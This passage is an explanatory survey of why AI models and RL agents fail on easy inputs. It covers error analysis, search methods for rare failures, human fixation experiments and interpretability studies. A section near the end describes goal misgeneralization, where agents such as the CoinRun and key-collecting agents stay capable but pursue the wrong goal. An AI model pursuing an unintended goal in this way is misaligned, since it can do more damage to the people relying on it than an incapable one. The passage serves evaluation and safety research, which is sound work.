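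The selection may also affect the ranking. Four of the five models used for filtering came from Google and Anthropic, and one from OpenAI. If new models share some weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the questions would be slightly harder for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 than for GPT-6.2 Astra. The size of this effect, if it exists, is unknown.

### Errors in reading pictures

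Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The two largest groups Rojas reports are misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

Part of this is due to the make-up of the test. Since 316 of the 544 questions include a picture, about 58% of errors would involve pictures even if errors were equally common on both kinds of question. A share of 73% means that errors were at least about twice as frequent on questions with pictures as on those without.

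These failures are real, but they are less paradoxical than a failure on the sibling problem. Counting mugs in a picture is not an easier version of proving a theorem, and a model can be excellent at one without having learned the other. The text questions are stronger evidence of failure on easier inputs because reading the input is rarely the difficulty, but they account for the smaller part of the errors.

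### What more reasoning changes

Letting models reason for longer improved their answers to HFE's text and symbolic questions much more than their answers to questions about pictures. This is probably because the model can still refer to all the information in a text question as it writes, so further reasoning can correct an earlier misreading. If the model has misperceived a picture, further reasoning may just build on the error.

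The content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. In Jo's first study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a median of 4.6 seconds to answer the car wash question with no system prompt. Assigning it the role of an expert adviser made its answers longer and raised the median to 7.6 seconds, but it was still wrong all 20 times. Adding STAR raised the median to 7.9 seconds, and the model answered correctly 17 times out of 20. In the longer answers without STAR, the model mostly added justifications for walking.

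The STAR template also made the model's few errors harder to correct. After an unstructured wrong answer, asking how the car would get washed nearly always led the model to change its answer. After a wrong answer that followed the STAR steps, the model did so in only two of four cases across two sets of instructions. Four cases are very few, but Jo's explanation is plausible: to change its answer, the model has to contradict a complete argument already in the text it is continuing.

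## How to search for failures on easy inputs

People found several of the failures above by guessing. Bhatia tried a nearly solved board, and a Mastodon user asked about a car wash. Guessing works less well for a robot or a game-playing agent, which can meet far more situations than anyone can think of, so researchers have developed systematic ways to search.

### Why random tests miss rare failures

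If a system fails on a random test with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see at least one failure with 95% confidence, a tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small p gives n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p.

A failure that occurs once in 100 tests takes about 300 tests to find, and one that occurs once in three million takes about nine million. A random 15-puzzle board has a one in three million chance of being at most 20 moves from solved. Only two boards are a single move from solved, and a tester would need about 16 trillion random boards to draw one of them, which is more than the total number of boards in the puzzle.

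By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stand. A typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so testers needed about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. Training had taken fewer than 300,000. A team that tested the agent for fewer episodes than it was trained on could easily have concluded that it never fell.

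Drawing more random tests from the training distribution won't reveal failures on inputs that the distribution never produces.

One low-effort improvement is to spread the tests evenly across levels of difficulty. Testing 100 boards at each distance from one to 50 moves (or all of them, where fewer exist) takes at most 5,000 tests. If the network fails on at least 3% of the boards at a given distance, these tests have at least a 95% chance of finding a failure there. This method requires a measure of difficulty and a way to make instances at every level, and it can still miss an unusual instance within a level.

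### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues train a second network to predict f(x), the probability that the agent fails from the starting condition x, such as the shape of a racetrack or the robot's initial pose. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples for learning f, so the network learns from earlier versions of the agent, which failed often and were already run during training.

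1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network on these records to predict failure.
3. Draw a batch of random starting conditions and pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
4. Run the final agent from there. If it succeeds, draw a new batch and try again.

The savings arise because a prediction takes almost no compute compared with running the agent. For each task, the table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a first failure across five agents, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

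| | Simulated car hits a wall | Simulated humanoid falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the expected time to a first failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

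Estimating the failure rate takes an extra step, because a search that favours dangerous starts will see too many failures. Each failure therefore gets a weight that corrects for how much the search favoured its starting condition:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · cᵢ.

Here p(x) is the probability of a starting condition under the original distribution, q(x) is its probability under the search, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose 1% of racetracks have a hairpin bend, and the car crashes on one in ten of those and never on other tracks, so the true failure rate is 0.1%. If half of 1,000 tests use hairpin tracks, the tester sees about 50 crashes, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%. A thousand random tests would include about one crash, which is too few for a useful estimate. The estimate varies least when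 q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x), so the best search also tests less dangerous starts.

This method can miss failures on easy inputs because it assumes that the final agent fails in roughly the same places as earlier versions, and because it draws starting conditions only from the training distribution. An early version of Bhatia's network would have failed on nearly every board, and its training data contained almost no easy ones, so a predictor could not have learned to treat easy boards differently. However, the humanoid's predictor gave higher failure probabilities to starts unlike any it had trained on. If a tester added easy instances to the batch by hand, a similar predictor might flag them just because they were unfamiliar.

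An even simpler method is to rerun the final agent from every start that caused a failure in training. This found failures much faster than random testing for most of the humanoid agents. For one agent it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those starts, though it still failed from others.

### Keeping a varied collection of failures

A search that only looks for the lowest success rate can return many versions of the same failure. Quality diversity algorithms avoid this by sorting what they find into a grid, called an archive, and keeping the best example in each cell. Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, used this approach to test an agent that finds its way through mazes. One axis of their archive is the number of walls. The other is the average length of the agent's path, up to a limit of 648 steps, which means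 that it never reached the goal. Their method, DSAGE, works as follows:

1. Generate random mazes and run the agent in each.
2. Train a surrogate, a network that looks at a maze and predicts which squares the agent will visit and how long its path will be.
3. Search for new mazes using only the surrogate's predictions, and fill a provisional archive with as many kinds as possible.
4. Run the agent in a spread-out sample of these mazes, and put each one in the cell where it actually belongs.
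5. Retrain the surrogate on the results and return to step 3.

DSAGE needed about 34,000 evaluations to build a collection as good as one that the same kind of search built with 100,000 evaluations and no surrogate. Each evaluation averages the results of 50 runs of the agent, so DSAGE still needed about 1.7 million runs.

In one maze from the collection, which had very few walls, the agent got stuck in the top half and ran out of time, yet it reached the goal in another maze full of walls and dead ends. Bhatt and colleagues present these as examples and don't report how common such pairs are. The agent's training had favoured mazes with high regret, where a better policy would do much better. An easy maze that the agent fails has high regret, so this training should in principle correct the failure, but only if the maze generator produces that maze.

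DSAGE looks for variety only along the axes that the tester chooses. The number of walls is a rough guide to difficulty, since an almost empty maze can still have a long route to the goal. Using the length of the shortest route as an archive axis would better separate failures on easy mazes from failures on hard ones. The surrogate is also inaccurate, with predictions of path length off by 97 steps on average, so the search may never test a maze that the surrogate wrongly predicts will be routine.

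MADRID, introduced in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), applies the same idea to TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. Mikayel Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes how the archive sorts situations by the ball's position into 160 areas of the pitch, with a separate layer for each of several reference policies. These policies include earlier versions of TiZero and simple hand-written bots. MADRID repeatedly takes a situation from the archive, changes it slightly and estimates the regret by comparing how the reference policy does against TiZero with how TiZero does against itself from the same position. The new situation replaces the one in its cell if its regret is higher.

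High-regret situations eventually filled the whole grid, so TiZero had weaknesses across the pitch. The hand-written bots exposed about as much regret as the intermediate versions of TiZero did. Comparison with a reference policy shows that a better result was possible, but it doesn't show that the situation was easy, and it misses any failure that all the reference policies share.

### Simplifying one step at a time

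The most direct method is to take an instance that the system solves and make it easier. Software testers use a similar technique called metamorphic testing when they don't know the right output for an input but do know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) adapted this technique to learned policies and proved that a failure found this way was avoidable.

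The proof is short. Let F(x) be the policy's probability of failing on instance x, and let F*(x) be the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If x is a simplified variant of y, the best possible policy does at least as well on x, so

F*(x) ≤ F*(y) ≤ F(y).

If the policy under test fails more often on x than on y, then F(x) > F(y) ≥ F*(x). Some other policy would therefore fail less often on x, and the tester can conclude this without knowing which policy it is.

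A search based on this principle needs an instance that the system solves, a list of allowed simplifications and a number of tries, k.

1. Run the system k times on the original instance and record its success rate.
2. Make every variant that differs by one simplification: one obstacle, unknown or constraint removed. Keep those for which the original solution still works.
3. Run the system k times on each variant.
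4. Flag any variant with a lower success rate than the original.
5. Run the flagged variants again with new tries, to rule out bad luck.
6. Simplify the variants further, again one step at a time, until there is nothing left to remove or the budget runs out.

A small maze illustrates the procedure. S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall. The policy under test is the right-hand rule. At each square, the agent turns right if possible, otherwise goes straight on, otherwise turns left, and otherwise turns back. The agent starts facing right.

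```
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . G # #
. . . . .
S . . # .
```

The rule involves no chance, so one try per variant is enough.

| Walls removed | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | Reaches the goal in 10 moves |
| The wall in the bottom row | Reaches the goal in 8 moves |
| The wall next to the goal | Never reaches the goal |
| The wall at the right edge | Never reaches the goal |
| All three | Never reaches the goal |

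The shortest route takes four moves in every version, so all three failures were avoidable. The two walls beside the goal form a barrier that sticks out from the edge of the maze, and following it to its tip leads to the goal. When either wall is missing, the rule leads back to the outer edge and around it forever. The single steps therefore show that the policy fails because it depends on a barrier that a good navigator would not need.

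It is less clear how large the steps should be. Ren and Liu's Sudoku results suggest that a network can do well on an instance and badly on a much easier one. Eniser and colleagues consider this unlikely for a policy, so they make only one small change at a time. Revealing one cell of a Sudoku grid with 55 blanks hardly changes it, and the known failures of the hierarchical reasoning model were on grids with a single blank row or cell. Trying every possible cell at every stage down to one blank would take 1,539 variants, so it is quicker to start by testing the grid with all but one blank filled in. If the network fails there, the tester can reveal the cells in a fixed order and keep halving the range between success and failure, which finds a point where success turns to failure in about six more tests. Halving could miss other such points if the network fails, recovers and fails again as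 cells are revealed.

Eniser and colleagues tested policies for three simple games. In Highway, a car has to get through traffic, and removing a car ahead makes the situation easier. They mostly worked in the opposite direction. They took a situation, added a car at a safe distance up to 500 times, and checked whether the policy did better in any of the harder versions. This identified an average of 553 of the 589 situations in which the policy failed more often than necessary. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, at least half of the situations in which the policy crashed were impossible to survive, so counting every crash as the policy's fault would have overstated its failures.

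*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice of comparisons for planning problems with a complete formal description. The program calculates how many fewer moves one instance must need than another. If instance x is at least three moves closer to its goal than instance y, a policy that takes 20 moves on y should need no more than 17 on x, so an 18-move solution to x is too long. This method catches wasted moves as well as outright failures, so it would apply to the aimless endgames of Leela Chess Zero. On a set of transport problems, comparing each situation with up to ten others exposed a flaw in 25.0% of the situations. Sharing results across situations and adding a conventional search raised this to 35.4%, close to the 35.6% found by all the tested methods combined.

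A comparison can't reveal a failure if the system fails on both instances. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool that includes such comparisons, describes these relations as necessary but not sufficient, so a policy can pass every comparison and still be incorrect. The tester also has to make sure that the variant is easier in every relevant way, which was difficult for some of HackAtari's game variants.

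### Checking that the instance had a solution

The original solution proves that a simplified variant is solvable, but a randomly generated instance may not be. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIProbe, a program that checks for this by giving each task to a separate planner as well as to the agent.

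AIProbe first chooses settings such as the size of a grid and the number of lava tiles in it. It spreads 100 samples evenly using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into 100 intervals and takes one value from each. Its planner then tries out sequences of actions in the simulator, backtracking when one ends badly, without using information about how the agent makes decisions. AIProbe attributes the agent's failure to the agent if the planner succeeds, and to the task if the planner finds no solution.

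The table shows averages for four of the test domains, with 10,000 tasks in each run.

| Domain | Solvable | Unsolvable | Solvable tasks the agent failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding another aircraft | 9,975 | 25 | 263 |
| Three agents sharing three landmarks | 9,939 | 48 | 98 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 |
| Crossing a grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 |

In the lava grid, the agent solved every task that had a solution. The other 68% of tasks had none, so without the check the agent would have looked hopeless.

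The planner had up to an hour and a half for each task, so this method takes a lot of compute. The Flappy Bird figures add up to only about 2,300 of the 10,000 tasks, probably because the planner often ran out of time. Finding a plan proves that a task is solvable, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the task is unsolvable, unless the search was exhaustive. Comparing the agent with the planner can also be unfair, because the planner can walk into a hidden danger, go back and choose another way, while an agent with a limited view gets only one attempt.

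AIProbe samples each task parameter evenly, so it produces some easy tasks without searching for them. Among 100 samples, one will have a lava value in the lowest 1% and one will have a grid size in the lowest 1%. The chance that these are the same sample is only 1%, so tasks that are easy in every respect remain rare. A tester who wants these has to sample the combinations deliberately, then use the planner's solution length to confirm that a failed task was short as well as solvable.

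### Testing the hardest cases first

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that an agent is more likely to fail when the task is harder. The tester states which value of each setting should be the most difficult, such as the highest starting speed. The paper's method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), tests near those values first and places each new test in the largest gap left by earlier ones. It needs no information about the agent's rewards or internal workings.

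The search method was tested on four agents that each failed fewer than three in every 1,000 random tests. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure.

| Task | Random tests | PRT | Best of four rival methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 492 | 63 | 658 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 70 | 567 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
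| Keeping a humanoid robot walking | 1,261 | 525 | 1,117 |

PRT needed between 2.4 and 7.8 times fewer tests than random testing, without training a predictor or running the agent beforehand. Three of the rival methods search for low rewards, which works badly in a task like pole balancing, where every success earns the same reward. Such methods can be much faster when rewards help locate failures, as they did in the valley. Guessing where the agent will fail can misdirect the search. Lin and colleagues expected the hardest start in the valley to be in the middle of the range, at position −0.5, but the failures clustered near −0.3.

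For the failures covered here, the assumption leads testers to the wrong inputs. Bhatia's network solves the boards furthest from the solution and fails on those nearest to it, so a tester who started with the hardest boards would see it succeed repeatedly. The same is true of the nearly finished Sudokus and of Kangaroo without its monkeys. Lin and colleagues recognize the problem and cite Eniser and colleagues' finding that an agent can succeed on a hard task and fail on an easier one. They therefore spread the remaining tests evenly. This eventually finds isolated failures, though they acknowledge that it is inefficient. It can only find failures within the ranges the tester has set, so if the number of enemies can vary from five to 20, no test will have zero.

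A small change to the method covers both possibilities. By default, PRT prioritizes both ends of each setting's range, so if one setting measures difficulty and its range extends down to trivial, PRT will test the easiest cases early as well as the hardest. The drawback is that some of the early tests go to cases that most agents pass.

### Reporting a failure

It is hard to interpret a failure found by searching without knowing how large the search was. A report should give the number of instances tried, the number of tries on each, the computing time and any training the search required. Finding an easy maze that the agent fails after only ten attempts suggests a common problem, whereas finding a weakness only after a very long search, as with KataGo, does not. Unsuccessful searches are also worth reporting, along with the kinds of instances they covered.

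Searching also makes a failure look worse than it is. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of solving each of 1,000 easy variants, and a tester tries each variant ten times. By chance alone, the system will solve about 11 or 12 of the variants seven times or fewer. If the tester reports only those variants, the system will seem to fail on them at least 30% of the time, although its true failure rate is 5%. Retesting the selected variants removes this error, but not the effect of choosing the instances in the first place, which also distorts the Unpuzzles scores.

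To estimate how often a failure occurs naturally, a tester has to choose a distribution of inputs. The weighted estimate of Uesato and colleagues uses the training distribution, so inputs that never occur in training get zero weight. This puts the frequency of the 15-puzzle failure near zero, yet a person checking whether the network works might well start with a board one or two moves from solved. A useful report therefore gives the failure's frequency under the training distribution and, if records of real use are available, its frequency in real use.

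The last check is whether the failure transfers to other models. The mazes that Ruderman and colleagues found did transfer, but the adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat other Go programs. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes transfer in the search by running every candidate test on a group of policies, five in its Breakout example, and keeping the tests that are hardest for the group as a whole. Evidence of transfer then has to come from policies that played no part in the selection, because the tests were chosen for being hard for the original group.

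## Whether a failure on an easy case shows that the task was never learned

When a program solves the hardest boards of the 15-puzzle and fails on a board one move from solved, it is tempting to conclude that it never learned the puzzle. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who has learned a task can do its easy cases.
2. This model fails on easy cases.
3. So the model has learned something other than the task.

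The conclusion follows from the two premises, but people violate the first fairly often, and the second is vaguer than it looks. Even where the argument works, "something other than the task" could mean several things, which lead to different expectations about where the model will fail next.

### Abilities that a test doesn't reveal

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what a person or animal knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They probably do expect things to fall and just have poor control of their hands. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines, including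 those that solve college-level mathematics problems but fail on 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone gives a similar example from image recognition. Nine networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touch or whether one encloses the other, but did little better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same. The test didn't seem to put them at a disadvantage, so they probably lacked the ability.

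When applying this distinction to models, a sympathetic tester can excuse almost any failure by changing the test until the model passes. At the least, the new test should not give away the answer or involve further training. Asking a model how the car will get washed if the user walks comes close to giving away the answer. In Firestone's example, networks that classified objects by texture switched to shape only when researchers trained them further, on images where texture was no guide. That shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, not that the original networks could already use it. The same is true of the Sudoku network that stopped failing on nearly finished grids after retraining.

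Moving a trivial puzzle to a new setting is a better test, and it raised most models' scores, so those models had some competence that the familiar wording had hidden. The 15-puzzle network also has part of the ability it seems to lack, since it makes the right last move when it reaches the same position at the end of a long game.

### How practice can hide an easy solution

The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that practice can stop people from finding a simple solution. Participants had three jars, A, B and C, and had to measure out a given amount of water. In the practice problems, the only method that worked was to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). Later problems also allowed a much shorter method, A − C. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, for instance, both 49 − 23 − 6 and 23 − 3 give 20.

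*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) summarizes Luchins's results. After five practice problems, over 80% of participants missed the short method on the next two. Luchins then gave them a problem that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed it. Only 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice failed. The failure was partly reversible, since more than half of the participants found the short solution when Luchins told them "Don't be blind" (Futility Closet, *The Einstellung Effect*, 2022).

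In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) varied how much practice they gave 81 students who had not heard of the experiment.

| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the short method when both worked | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that required it | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
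| Used it afterwards when both worked | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

The groups averaged only 13 or 14 people, so the individual percentages are rough. These students were also harder to mislead than Luchins's participants. After five practice problems, all of them solved the problem that required the short method, and it took 40 practice problems to produce a failure rate close to the original one. But the trend is clear, and it resembles the effect of skewed training data on a network. The last row shows that many people began to use the short method after meeting one problem that the long method couldn't solve, though fewer did so if they had practised a lot.

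Experts are also vulnerable to this effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed strong chess players a position where they could force checkmate with either a famous five-move sequence or a less familiar three-move one. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that the famous sequence no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second position.

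| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short mate, both available | Found it, famous mate removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

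The famous mate made experts perform like players about three standard deviations weaker, who would normally have almost no chance of beating them. Other experts guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the short mate, but none did.

In a later experiment, described in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked players' eye movements. Players who had found the famous mate said they were looking for a shorter one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the mate they had already found.

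These experiments refute the premise that anyone who has learned a task can do its easy cases, if "can" means "will when asked". None of the candidate masters found the three-move mate while the famous one was available, although all of them were able to find it.

### Where the comparison with models holds

The closest parallel to the chess players is language models that answer altered versions of famous puzzles. In both cases, a familiar pattern triggers an old solution, and removing the pattern improves performance. Reasoning models that identify a changed condition and then return to the old solution also resemble the chess players whose eyes returned to the famous mate.

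Two other differences weaken the comparison between people and models. A warning helped more than half of Luchins's participants, but telling models to follow the literal wording of altered problems recovered only about a tenth of their lost score. The strongest chess players were the least affected, but stronger models were not consistently less affected, and the model that solved the most genuine riddles did worst on the altered ones.

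The comparison with Luchins's water-jar experiments mostly fails for the 15-puzzle network. Nearly everyone in those experiments could find the short method before the practice, so the practice must have kept them from finding it afterward. The network had no ability before its training, so the training can't have suppressed an earlier success on easy boards. People also tend to notice when a method has stopped working, and many of Luchins's participants declared the final problem impossible, whereas the network made its first wrong moves with high confidence.

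The human failures are also milder. The chess players who missed the three-move mate still found a forced win. Neither experiment shows people failing at anything as simple as filling the last cell of a Sudoku. Human fixation therefore makes the models' failures less strange but doesn't fully explain them.

### How often a model has to fail, and at what

The premise that a model fails on easy cases doesn't specify how often. A useful standard is whether the model succeeds less often on easy cases than on hard ones, which is clearly true of the 15-puzzle network but probably not of the Sudoku network. This is more useful than counting a single failure, since people who have learned arithmetic still make occasional mistakes. It is also more useful than requiring the model to fail every time, which would rule out the Sudoku network because it solved most nearly finished grids.

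"The task" is ambiguous as well. The 15-puzzle network was trained to solve random boards, and it nearly always does. But people understand the puzzle to include every board that can occur, and the network did not learn to solve all of those. The conclusion that it learned something else is therefore right only about the task people had in mind. That task matters more to someone who wants to use the network, because users don't choose their boards at random.

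### Three accounts of what the model has learned

A model that fails on easy cases might have learned a general procedure that some inputs don't trigger. It might have learned many local rules that each work for part of the training range. Or it might rely on a shortcut. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| What the model has learned | Which easy cases it fails | Effect of adding a little easy training data | Whether other models fail on the same cases |
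| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A general procedure with faulty triggering | Those in an unfamiliar form; the same case succeeds in a familiar form | Repairs most easy cases, including kinds that are not in the new data | Often, if the same forms were missing from their training |
| A collection of local rules | Those unlike the training data, in no simple pattern | Repairs only cases similar to the new data | They share the gaps but behave differently inside them |
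| A shortcut | Those where the cue is missing or misleading | Repairs the failure if the cue becomes unreliable in training | Usually, and with similar errors, if the cue worked in their training too |

Two of the Atari games show how transfer can help distinguish these accounts. In Pong, five of six agents failed in the same way, as expected if they all used the opponent's paddle as a cue. In Freeway, the effect of stopping the cars varied between agents and depended on where the cars were parked. All six agents had trained on the same game, so chance seems to have largely determined how they behaved around parked cars, which fits local rules better than a shared shortcut.

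Chance can greatly affect results outside the training range. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that small networks trained on addition from different random starting points performed noticeably differently on numbers longer than those in training. Longer numbers are harder, but training doesn't fully determine behavior on easy inputs outside its range either, so chance can affect those results too.

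KataGo remained weak to new kinds of ring after extra training, which also supports the explanation that it learned local rules. If it already had a general way of judging rings and had only failed to apply it, the training should have fixed much more. The car wash question fits faulty triggering better, because the model could use the relevant fact once someone drew attention to it. But the model had also relied on distance as a shortcut, and a misleading cue like this may trigger the wrong procedure, so the two explanations can be combined.

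The evidence on repair is weaker than it looks, because few experiments added only a little easy data. The Sudoku repair added an easier copy of every puzzle, which is enough data to fix the failure under any of the three accounts. A better test would add a few thousand 15-puzzle boards one to three moves from solved to the training data, then test the network on boards ten moves from solved. The network should succeed on those boards if it has learned a general procedure, and still fail if it has learned only local rules.

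### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for rules or procedures in the network itself. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for short sums in four language models, including Llama 3 8B. They replaced the activity of individual parts of the network with activity recorded on a different sum and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the later layers to produce most of the correct answers.

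Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as an even first number. Each adds a little support for 158 or helps later layers to do so. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into one of their categories. Switching off all the neurons in a category lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that the category should cover, and by less on others.

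This mechanism can get a sum wrong even when many rules apply. The sums that Llama got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Llama would therefore get an easy sum right only if the rules that apply to it together gave the right answer enough support.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something closer to a general procedure in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in a newer Llama. The models represent a number partly as positions on several dials, which return to their starting points after 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. To add 27 and 15, a model in effect turns the ten-step dial 5 steps past 7, to 2. It does the same on the other dials, and their combined positions identify 42.

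The two findings may describe the same process at different scales. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be responding to the two-step dial, and Kantamneni and Tegmark were able to model individual neurons in terms of the dials. But Nikankin and colleagues think these repeating patterns are only part of a more complicated mechanism.

GPT-J correctly added only 80.5% of pairs of numbers below 100, and the newer Llama 98.0%. If the models do use the dials, a general procedure can still produce many errors, so errors alone can't show that a model lacks one.

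A newer study, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models use separate rules for a different elementary task, comparing quantities. The researchers asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, which a person would answer by converting both lengths to the same unit. The models were accurate when the lengths were very different and much less so when they were close. When neither length was more than about 1.6 times the other, the true difference in length explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly one Qwen model preferred one answer. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%.

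Changing the parts of the network that represent these cues also shifted its answers more than changing the parts that represent the converted lengths. The drop in accuracy for close lengths appeared in all the models tested, as one would expect if they had learned similar cues. These results are evidence against the explanation that the models only convert units, but a model could still convert units in some cases and use cues in others.

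Near-perfect performance doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a general procedure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravity. For a comparison model that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the search gave the correct law every time.

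A network that predicted orbits very accurately failed to predict forces, which is a different task but not an easier one. Astronomers could predict orbits before Newton, so this failure doesn't mean that the network would go wrong on a simple orbit. But it does show that a network can predict very accurately without using the law that produced the data. In the board game Othello, networks that usually chose legal moves often reconstructed the board wrongly but still got the set of legal moves right. They had learned the distinctions that training rewarded, but often confused boards that differed in other ways.

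These language models are all small by current standards, and none of the studies examined the internals of the systems that fail on nearly solved puzzles. The studies make local rules and cues plausible explanations for such failures, but they don't show which one applies to a particular system.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also fail an easy case while keeping every skill the case requires. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this from a loss of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. In CoinRun, an agent that dies or gets stuck has lost capability, while the agent that ran past the coin was still capable but pursued the wrong goal.

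The formal definition asks which kind of explanation makes the agent's path through the environment more likely. The agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward and, on average,

Σ P(goal) · P(path | goal) > Σ P(rule) · P(path | rule).

The left side averages over agents that pursue various goals, and the right side averages over fixed, untrained rules of behaviour. An agent trying to reach the end of a level is much more likely to get there skilfully than an arbitrary rule is, so the left side is larger.

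One of the paper's experiments tested an agent on what was arguably an easier case. The agent earned reward for opening chests in a maze, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was worthwhile. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so keys were no longer scarce and the task should have been easier. The agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which wasted time. It could clearly find keys and open chests, but it treated keys as valuable in themselves.

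A small change to the training data can greatly reduce the failure. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels was enough. A similar agent, trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, needed more variety. It still headed for the corner when the cheese could be anywhere in a small area around it during training, and did so less often only as that area became quite large.

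Such agents have learned something other than the intended task, but their failure does not show that they lack the skills for it. The distinction matters for safety because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incapable one. It is harder to draw for language models. A model that looks for a trick in a riddle that has none may be competently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have misread the question, and its answer alone rarely shows which.

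### Failing easy questions while proving theorems

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and could adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. One cautionary example is a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements. On this view, researchers should expect AI's performance to be uneven, because tests designed for people rely on abilities occurring together as they do in humans.

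One could reply that these failures can't mean much, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have models that still fail some elementary questions, yet AI systems from the same companies have proved major theorems. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by reading his questioner's face, but a computer that checks every step of a proof gives no such cues. These results rule out the claim that failing an easy question shows a general inability to reason.

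The reply doesn't show that the models are reliable. A mathematician can run a model many times and keep one proof that passes the check, which counts as success under pass@k. Routine work usually needs something closer to pass^k, because people use the answers without checking each one. The same model can do very well by the first standard and noticeably worse by the second, so the theorems and the elementary mistakes don't contradict each other.

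### From success on hard work to reliability on easy work

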